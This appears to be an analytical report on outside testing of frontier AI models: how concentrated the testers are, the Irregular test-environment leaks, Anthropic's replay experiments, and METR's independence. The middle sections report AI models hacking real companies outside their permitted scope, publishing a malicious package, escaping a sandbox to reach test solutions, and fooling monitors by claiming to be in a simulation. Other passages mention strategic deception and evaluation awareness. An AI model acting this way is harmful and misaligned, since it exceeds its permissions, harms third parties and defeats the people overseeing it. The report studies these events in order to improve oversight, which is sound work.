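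Those three figures rest on one mention each, though, and a single mention always gives an HHI of 1. Adding mentions from neighbouring models provides a rough check. SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risk, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 names METR as an outside tester for AI research, so both areas stay at 1 with two mentions. But UK AISI worked on the cyber safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and adding that mention would halve the hacking score to 0.5. The alignment score would rise to 0.56 if UK AISI's two sections on GPT-6 Astra counted as one mention.

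Shares of revenue could also look very different from shares of mentions, because a two-day check and a four-month investigation each count once, and the table includes UK AISI, which earns no fees. There appears to be no public record of what any lab has paid a tester. One reason is that the sample contract terms OpenAI has published make the terms of the agreement confidential.

The index can also measure how much a tester relies on a few labs. Apollo's list has 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. That gives an HHI of 0.60. If OpenAI stopped inviting Apollo, Apollo would lose three-quarters of this work, whether or not OpenAI pays for it.

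### Why labs use so few testers

Each additional tester increases the risk that a lab's secrets could leak. OpenAI makes its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it sometimes gives them versions of a model without the usual safeguards, which would be valuable to criminals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key only gave access to public models, but the theft would still concern a lab's security team. These risks give testers that have already built secure systems and earned a lab's trust a large advantage over newcomers.

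Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and some tests also need equipment that outsiders lack. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it estimated the worst case by training a version to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because the infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside the major labs. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

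Short deadlines also favour testers who already have suitable tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, for work that usually involves at least thousands of simulated attacks. (The New York Times reported days or weeks, which may include longer projects.) SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Nobody can design a good test of biological risk from scratch in four days, so labs need testers who already have one and whose staff are free when the model is ready. Labs also release models often. Apollo tested four OpenAI models between February and July 2026, and each job made it a more convenient choice for the next one.

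Secrecy, skill and speed would limit the number of testers even if labs wanted many more. But labs also choose whom to admit and on what terms, and OpenAI's embedded evaluators show how much those choices matter. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators. Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

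Critics said the programme was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

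Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine has an interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the terms of the assessment is largely consistent with the assessors' own accounts.

The group of testers is growing, however. OpenAI's 2025 survey answer did not include SecureBio, Transluce or Goodfire. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's business far more easily than a startup could. It is unclear whether Accenture has enough people who can find subtle faults in a frontier model.

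### What concentration costs and what it buys

The most obvious risk of concentration is a shared error, as in Irregular's 2026 accidents. Counting testers may understate this risk, because different organisations can use the same tests. CyScenarioBench, one of the sets of tests that Irregular ran on GPT-6 Astra, also appears in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. The British government has used SOLVE, a framework from Irregular. If one of these tools measured the wrong thing, a second tester who relied on it would repeat the error.

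Concentration gives testers little power over the labs, because a lab can test its own model or release it with less outside testing, while a tester can't get the model elsewhere. If a lab had to have a hacking test and only Irregular could do it, Irregular could insist on publishing everything. The sample terms that OpenAI published reflect this imbalance. A tester may use its work in research publications only if it submits them to OpenAI and gets written approval first. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the reasons for which it may refuse.

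More competition among testers wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a lab with twenty testers to choose from could replace one that demanded the right to publish with one that didn't. An established specialist is harder to replace, and its absence is easier to notice. Apollo won better terms for its embedded pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affected its conclusions. Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and says so in its public list.

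The same list shows that at least one tester kept its access after a harsh finding. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic let Apollo test another model that September. This is only one case, though, and no Anthropic model appears on the list after Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The list doesn't explain that gap, which could have many causes.

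Testers who have seen many models also notice problems that a newcomer might miss, because they can compare new results with earlier ones. SecureBio tests whether models refuse to help someone get round the checks meant to stop dangerous biological orders. When it switched off the separate filters around an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model rarely refused. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had behaved differently under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the change, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

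Repeated testing by the same people also makes the results easier to interpret. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber set, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If two firms had tested the models on different challenges, it would be unclear how much of that gap came from the models. Apollo can compare models from different labs in the same way. It reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of *evaluation awareness* (a model's recognition that it is being tested) it had ever observed.

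Most of these benefits don't require a single tester for each risk, though. Two organisations could run the same challenges on separate systems, which would keep the results comparable and expose mistakes in either set-up. They would still share any fault in the challenges, so each would also need some tests of its own. This would cost more and give another organisation sensitive material, but it seems worthwhile for the handful of models that could do serious harm.

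### Government testers

Public institutes seem to be natural second testers because they need neither fees from labs nor grants from donors. The UK AI Security Institute, which has the most mentions in the table above, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI, its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, also works with OpenAI. Both institutes still depend on labs for access, which lets the labs control how much time they get.

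OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for hacking, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. UK AISI had the skill to check this and no financial stake in the result, but it couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly overstated, because outsiders took part in OpenAI's campaigns, but the public did have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they found.

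Public testers also answer to politicians. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain replaced it with "security", and the American institute became a centre for "standards and innovation". A government may choose a new name because it wants more work on weapons and hacking and less on other risks. The British institute, UK AISI, hasn't narrowed its work that far, since it tested GPT-6 Astra for alignment in 2026.

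CAISI is in a more awkward position because its staff work for the administration of President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. If they found that a model had tried to escape human control, they would be contradicting the president. A British government that wanted AI companies to invest in the country would also have a reason to dislike an alarming report. These are conflicts of interest, just as a fee is, but a government's interests differ from those of a company that depends on labs for business. If an institute and a private firm tested the same model separately and agreed, that would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two firms with the same clients.

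## What did the failures in Irregular's test environment show?

The break-ins during Irregular's hacking tests happened because an error left supposedly offline models connected to the internet. They eventually involved Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some critics of AI alarm saw the break-ins as one supplier's mistake, which the press reported four times, while other people saw evidence of what AI models do when nothing restrains them.

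### What the models did

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure their underlying ability.

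Irregular had given one fictional target company a name that matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, found the real company online, and broke into it in four runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the library removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it elsewhere, and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped once it recognised the company was real.

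On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's system and read one person's personal information.

The other labs said less. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then used credentials it found to operate the site. In a statement, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited unnamed sources who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also changed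 the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that only one of them shared a name with the fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password to enter that company's system. It entered the other two with credentials it found in public online repositories. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that all three shared the target's name, but gives less detail about each break-in.

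### Seven weeks of disclosures

The fault went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two affected organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

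Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case the next day. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the Gemini break-ins on 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Irregular had told all the labs concerned in late July. Google said it hadn't needed to announce anything because its safety measures had worked, as Gemini had stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. But Gemini was already inside their systems by then. Google did make sure the three companies knew.

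Irregular's own statements were less than frank. In early August Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a report for The Record, asked the company whether the fault had affected any other clients. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". Since Irregular had already told Google about the Gemini cases, the honest answer was yes. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", though Google would say nothing in public for another five weeks. (Further down, the post mentions only "some of the relevant parties".)

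A duty of confidentiality to Google may explain the silence, but it doesn't excuse the word "all". The episode also shows a drawback of having testers whose only large customers are labs. Irregular had good reason to let each lab choose when to speak publicly, so the public was the last to learn how big the problem was.

Martin also objected to Irregular's claim that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", because Anthropic had described its model going to "extensive lengths" to publish the package. This criticism is weaker, since Anthropic also said that its models used basic techniques, and a long, persistent attack can be technically simple.

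### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They contained the seventh run and the fourth incident, so preparing for an outside review improved the count before METR reported anything. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar severity.

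Irregular puts the rate of these failures at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which is consistent, although the two companies based their counts on different sets of tests.

By either figure, the incidents were rare, because they depended on unusual conditions. A model had to be in a faulty environment, and usually had to fail at its assigned task, before it went looking elsewhere. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves once those conditions are met.

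### Was it the "same underlying issue"?

Irregular says all the disclosures refer to "the same underlying issue" and that it came from a single test scenario. Its post focuses on the scenario with the shared name, in which a model had to help a malicious employee access a company's confidential data. The labs' accounts and press reports on Meta and Google describe more varied cases.

| Lab and model | Made public | How the model ended up in a real system | Did it stop by itself? |
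|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | 30 July | A real company shared the fictional target's name | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Real systems installed its malicious package | No |
| Anthropic, internal research model | 30 July | It searched for a target that had shut down | Yes, after breaking in |
| OpenAI, model not named | 4 August | A real website shared the fictional target's name | Not reported |
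| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 August | A security weakness in an outside service | Not reported |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 September | It had cut off its own target and couldn't end the task | No, though it tried to quit eight times |
| Google, Gemini (three break-ins) | 18 September | One shared name; two sets of credentials found online | Yes, after getting in, according to Google |

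Irregular is right that all of these incidents depended on open internet access. It is wrong that they came from a single scenario, at least for Anthropic, which says its first three incidents each happened in a different scenario. The shared name explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI incidents and one of Google's, but it had nothing to do with the malicious package or the two models that lost their targets.

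Anthropic was also partly responsible for the error, which it called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic wrote prompts that set no boundaries, and it says both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the logs. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's set-up with its customers in writing.

### One mistake or several warnings?

Constantin argues that four labs losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do, but that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers. This is correct about containment, so an estimate of how often test environments leak should count Irregular's fault once, however many labs it affected. There may also be fewer victims than incidents, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain.

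The shared fault also helps to show how models behave after a leak, because it gave models from four labs much the same opportunity to break into a real system. Several treated evidence of a real target as part of the exercise, and only some stopped. Irregular, however, says the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model, because the domain was poorly protected and most frontier models could easily have broken in. That explains why the break-in shows little about a model's skill, but it doesn't address whether the model should have broken in. If anything, weak protection makes the incident a harder test of judgement.

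In July Anthropic's view was close to Irregular's. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an *alignment* failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything around it was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour partly to two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

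This revision makes one of Anthropic's own products look worse, which gives it some credibility. But the same document shows newer Claude models behaving better, which is commercially convenient for Anthropic, so the experiments matter more than the company's motive.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents to find out why the models carried on. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the computers that the tested model was interacting with. An AI grader then judged whether the tested model still took the harmful action.

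For Mythos 5, the researchers chose one point where the model was exploring what it could reach and another where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, or signs that it was fake. For Opus 4.7, they varied the evidence that the company was real and that the model had no permission to be there.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
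|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit | Nothing | Said the target might be real in about 11% of replays; acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| Mythos 5, about to commit | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88%; still acted in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | 0% published the package by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to publish it |
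| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the last thing it read | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 69% acted against the real company |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | About 67% acted |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23% acted |
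| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model saying that access was prohibited | 0% acted |

(Much of what Opus 4.7 did in these replays was only reading, sometimes of public pages. Without any added evidence, about 21% of replays involved something more intrusive.)

The Mythos 5 results are more troubling. Strong hints changed what the model wrote about its situation but barely changed what it did. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task.

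Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It usually accepted that the company was real but assumed that the exercise had authorised the attack. Once the researchers made it clear that nobody had authorised it, the model mostly backed off.

Replays also undermined the most reassuring part of Anthropic's July account, that its newest model had recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic now says the outcome may have been lucky. The same caution applies to Google's defence. Three stops out of three are better evidence than one, but a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still stop three times in a row about one time in twenty.

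Every replay behind these percentages starts from a run that had already gone wrong, with the model's earlier behaviour still in its context, so the rates will be higher than for a model starting afresh. An AI grader produced the scores, and Anthropic says that comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check at least that part of the analysis.

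### Effort's "zero percent"

Effort, by contrast, argues that "exactly zero percent" of the agents went rogue, because hacking fell to zero once Anthropic's employees told the models not to hack real systems. It concludes that Anthropic and Irregular bear all the responsibility.

The 0% figure comes from the Mythos 5 replay with the added line, and Effort misdescribes that replay. The line stated a fact about the host and did not tell the model to stop. When researchers instead reminded Mythos 5 of its instructions, it carried on in 10% of replays when the reminder was fresh and in 60% when it was three turns old. The 0% also covers only one route to publishing the package. In some replays, the model looked for another route that it could regard as simulated. Effort's description would fit the last test of Opus 4.7 much better, but that test involved a different model and incident.

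A model that stops when someone tells it outright about a danger may not stop without that warning. In the real incidents, nobody could have given a warning because nobody knew about the open connection.

Effort has better support for its objection to the word "rogue". Anthropic found no sign that any of its models had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. Describing these incidents as machines rebelling against their makers therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

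Effort is also right that the companies are responsible, although the experiment doesn't show it. It treats Anthropic's talk of "recklessness" as a way of blaming the AI. But Anthropic made the AI, so a defect in its judgement is as much the company's responsibility as an open connection. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

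Effort also claims that Anthropic and Irregular are using paid influencers to distract the public from their guilt. It cites links between Irregular's founders, effective altruist groups and those groups' funders, but none of these links is evidence that anyone paid for a distraction. The claim also fits poorly with Anthropic's published account, which describes the misconfiguration, the vague prompts and the training mistake.

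### Irregular's Israeli base

Effort also makes the legal argument that, because Irregular is an Israeli firm, its leaders, staff and records may be beyond the reach of American oversight. This rests on Irregular's offices in Tel Aviv and a company registered there, Pattern Tech Ltd. An American investigator could well find it harder to question people or seize records in Israel than in California.

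But Effort also identifies a linked company, Pattern Labs Tech Inc., which is incorporated in Delaware, so American courts have jurisdiction over it. Much would depend on which of the two companies signed the labs' contracts, and the contracts are private. US authorities can also go through the labs that hire the testers. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning its containment and monitoring, and how it decides to reduce a model's guardrails for a test. A lab could solve much of the remaining problem by requiring its testers to keep their logs in the United States.

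Jurisdiction affects who can investigate the error and who can be held liable for it, but it doesn't help explain the error. The same concern would apply to any foreign tester, including one run by the British government.

Effort suggests that Irregular's conduct could, under certain conditions, violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers intentional unauthorised access. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent, because Irregular and Anthropic both say they didn't know about the open connection. Martin asked Irregular and its customers whether law enforcement had contacted them, and none answered.

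### Two cases without Irregular

Irregular's carelessness does not explain all of the trouble, because two other cases from the same month had nothing to do with the firm.

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym in its own isolated environment. The models' only network access was through an internal service for installing software packages. As OpenAI tells it, they spent a great deal of computing effort finding a way out, then exploited a chain of weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems and in Hugging Face's. They were after the test's solutions, which were in Hugging Face's database. Anthropic notes that the escape relied on a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. Nobody had left this door ajar, so the "misconfigured supplier" explanation doesn't apply. (The models still seem to have been pursuing a narrow goal, which was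 to pass the test.)

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, gave models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions identified the simulated networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The rest involved another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing, and Martin reports that these included inventing online personas and sending phishing emails to real software developers.

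The institute did catch the problem sooner. It started the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular and its customers had missed theirs for months, so better monitoring would clearly have limited the damage. But monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the monitor also accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably.

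In each case, a capable model had been told to hack something, and the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards. Few customers will use a model under those conditions, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also simulated ordinary coding work, with tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

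The newer models did less well in simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of those runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which raises the rates. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly described the environment as fake.

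## How independent is METR from the companies it evaluates?

METR has worked with five large AI developers, and it now has more access to Anthropic than any other outside group does. If METR isn't independent, much of what the public knows about frontier models is less reliable than it seems. In September 2026, critics attacked its independence on two grounds.

Kevin Bass argued that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic because many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. He valued the Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz's foundation at more than $7 billion, and called the foundation the "overwhelming funder" of a network of safety groups.

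*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile piece in The Blaze, summarizes the New York Post's complaints about the people connected to METR. The Post said that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose head, Paul Christiano, had shared a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. It also said that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and that several of its staff came from Oxford. These complaints fit David Sacks's picture of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

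METR addresses part of this question in its published policies, where it says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that its assessments of companies disclose any conflict of interest it couldn't remove.

### From Moskovitz's shares to METR

Bass's argument requires Anthropic's share price to affect METR's income, through several organisations in between.

| Alleged link | Status | Evidence |
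|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put Anthropic shares into a foundation | Documented | Forbes reported it, and Moskovitz says all their shares are there |
| The foundation is Good Ventures | Unsupported by its tax filing, though likely | The filing doesn't name Anthropic |
| The shares are worth over $7 billion | Documented only as a maximum | Forbes estimated a stake of up to 0.8% |
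| The shares fund Coefficient Giving | Disputed | Its chief executive says the shares didn't go there |
| Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures funds METR | Unsupported | METR names neither as a funder |
| Anthropic pays METR | Unsupported | METR denies it, and nobody has produced a payment |

Protos says that Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. The $7 billion figure comes from multiplying the two, which gives $7.7 billion, the most the stake could be worth at that valuation. In November 2025, Forbes had estimated the stake at $500 million.

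Bass also says that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available filing, which names hundreds of public stocks but groups private holdings into generic categories. If that total left out the Anthropic shares, adding their $7.7 billion would make them about 43% of the portfolio. They would be more than half only if the filing had already counted more than about $2.4 billion of their value, assuming nothing else changed. Either way, the foundation would lose a large part of its assets if Anthropic collapsed.

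The denial from Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger doesn't rule out that Anthropic's success could help pay for grants. A foundation that gains billions on one investment can afford to give away more of its other money, even if no Anthropic share ever reached Coefficient Giving. Bass therefore has a reasonable point about this link.

Bass's case is weakest at its last link, to METR. METR's website doesn't name Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its funders. They could still have contributed, because the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors. But Bass would need to show that their money reached METR, which so far is only a possibility.

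Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made a grant to ARC in 2022. ARC housed the team that became METR but also did other research, so the grant wasn't for that team alone. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it was leaving ARC, and it took its present name as a separate nonprofit that December. The 2022 grant can't have come from shares that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a foundation in 2025.

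Even if every link in Bass's chain held, METR would have a weaker incentive to please Anthropic than a paid contractor, which a client can drop after one bad report. METR would lose money through this chain only if its report reduced Anthropic's value enough to make the foundation cut its giving, and the cut affected METR. A report that forced Anthropic to stop selling its models might do that, but criticism of a risk assessment almost certainly wouldn't.

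### METR's donors and its rules about them

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) gives METR's share as about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

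Protos doubled this figure to get "annualized funding commitments of $142M". That is a weak extrapolation, because the committed money may arrive over several years and nothing suggests that METR will raise as much in the next six months. The number also makes it look as if METR spends $142 million a year, but funding commitments don't measure spending.

The funders that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought it donations. Many are not effective altruist organisations. METR doesn't say how much each gave, so an outsider can't tell whether it could easily manage without its largest donor, which matters more for its independence than how many funders it has.

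METR gets some of its income from two public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests the same models, helps fund it, and a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control provides a small part of its income. Neither gives METR a reason to go easy on a lab, and a body that regulates AI might even prefer to hear that AI is dangerous. But because the British institute helps fund METR, their findings may not be fully independent when they agree about a model.

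METR has tightened its rule on donations from people who work at labs. In an undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to gifts from lab employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. This limit was loose because lab employees often hold shares in their employer, so METR could in principle have drawn almost half its money from people with a direct stake in its findings. There is no public figure for how much it took from them.

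The rule is now much stricter. METR's *Why donate?* says METR can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It's unclear when METR changed the rule, but its page on the donation site Every.org already included the ban on 25 August 2026, about three weeks before Bass's post. METR therefore didn't introduce the ban in response to him.

As worded, the ban covers employees but not investors, so Moskovitz could give METR money directly. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy, and METR evaluates Google's models. A rule against donors with large holdings in AI companies would be harder to follow, since many rich people and most endowments own some Google shares. METR could at least publish the size of its biggest gifts and ask those donors to disclose their stakes in labs.

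### Access is a separate conflict

Even if METR refuses a lab's money, it still relies on the lab for access to unreleased models and internal records. METR also receives what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied access and tokens.

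Free tokens are a benefit in kind, and publishing their value would be reasonable. If a lab stopped supplying them, METR could presumably use its $71 million to buy the same use of public models. But labs don't sell access to their unreleased models, so donations couldn't replace that access if a lab withdrew it. Fear of losing it could influence METR even if none of its donors had any connection to Anthropic.

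Access also affects whom METR hires and where it works. METR wrote in the fundraising post that it competes with labs for the same researchers and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

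This is a better criticism than the Post's because it concerns the people who do the work now. Christiano once shared a house with Anthropic's Amodei, but he is the former head of an organization that METR has since left. Barnes's student politics and her colleagues' time at Oxford aren't ties to Anthropic. They may indicate which risks METR's staff take seriously, but someone who worries about AI has no obvious reason to favor an AI company.

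Gyges's standard would be hard to apply, because few people can assess frontier models and many of them have friends or former partners at a lab. METR could still keep staff off work involving labs where they have close personal ties, which is easier than replacing them. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest, but disclosure alone only gives readers a reason to be careful.

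### The embedded-evaluator agreements

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave METR a form of access that is supposed to be harder to use as leverage over METR. Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, CNA reports. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

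UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This right is valuable because a lab that removed an embarrassing finding by calling it "architecture" would risk a public complaint. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

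Anthropic designed three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic presumably decides who belongs in each tier, so it could punish an evaluator by moving it down without expelling it.

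Press accounts of the agreement don't mention an end date or who can end it, a serious omission. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Banks can't remove these inspectors, because the law put them there. In his September essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators as a commitment Anthropic was making "unilaterally". Unless the contract prevents it, Anthropic can presumably withdraw that commitment unilaterally too. Gyges raised this objection a month before the agreement, and the reported terms don't resolve it.

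Anthropic had already announced a separate agreement with METR in early September. METR would spend eight weeks investigating the four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside systems, with access to employees and internal transcripts. The Blaze notes that Anthropic left open the possibility of an extension.

OpenAI's embedded programme, which also includes METR, seems to give evaluators less access to internal messages and staff than Anthropic does. If METR's reports on OpenAI turn out vaguer than its reports on Anthropic, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was unequal access or favouritism.

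### What METR has reported

METR's findings are better evidence of its independence than its rules are. The table lists its main published findings about particular labs since October 2025. The last column is a judgement of how the lab would probably have received each finding.

| Date | Lab | METR's finding | Welcome to the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low | Yes |
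| March 2026 | Anthropic | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is low, with some disagreements | Mostly |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Its systems for monitoring AI agents have several new vulnerabilities | No |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Its report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research | No |
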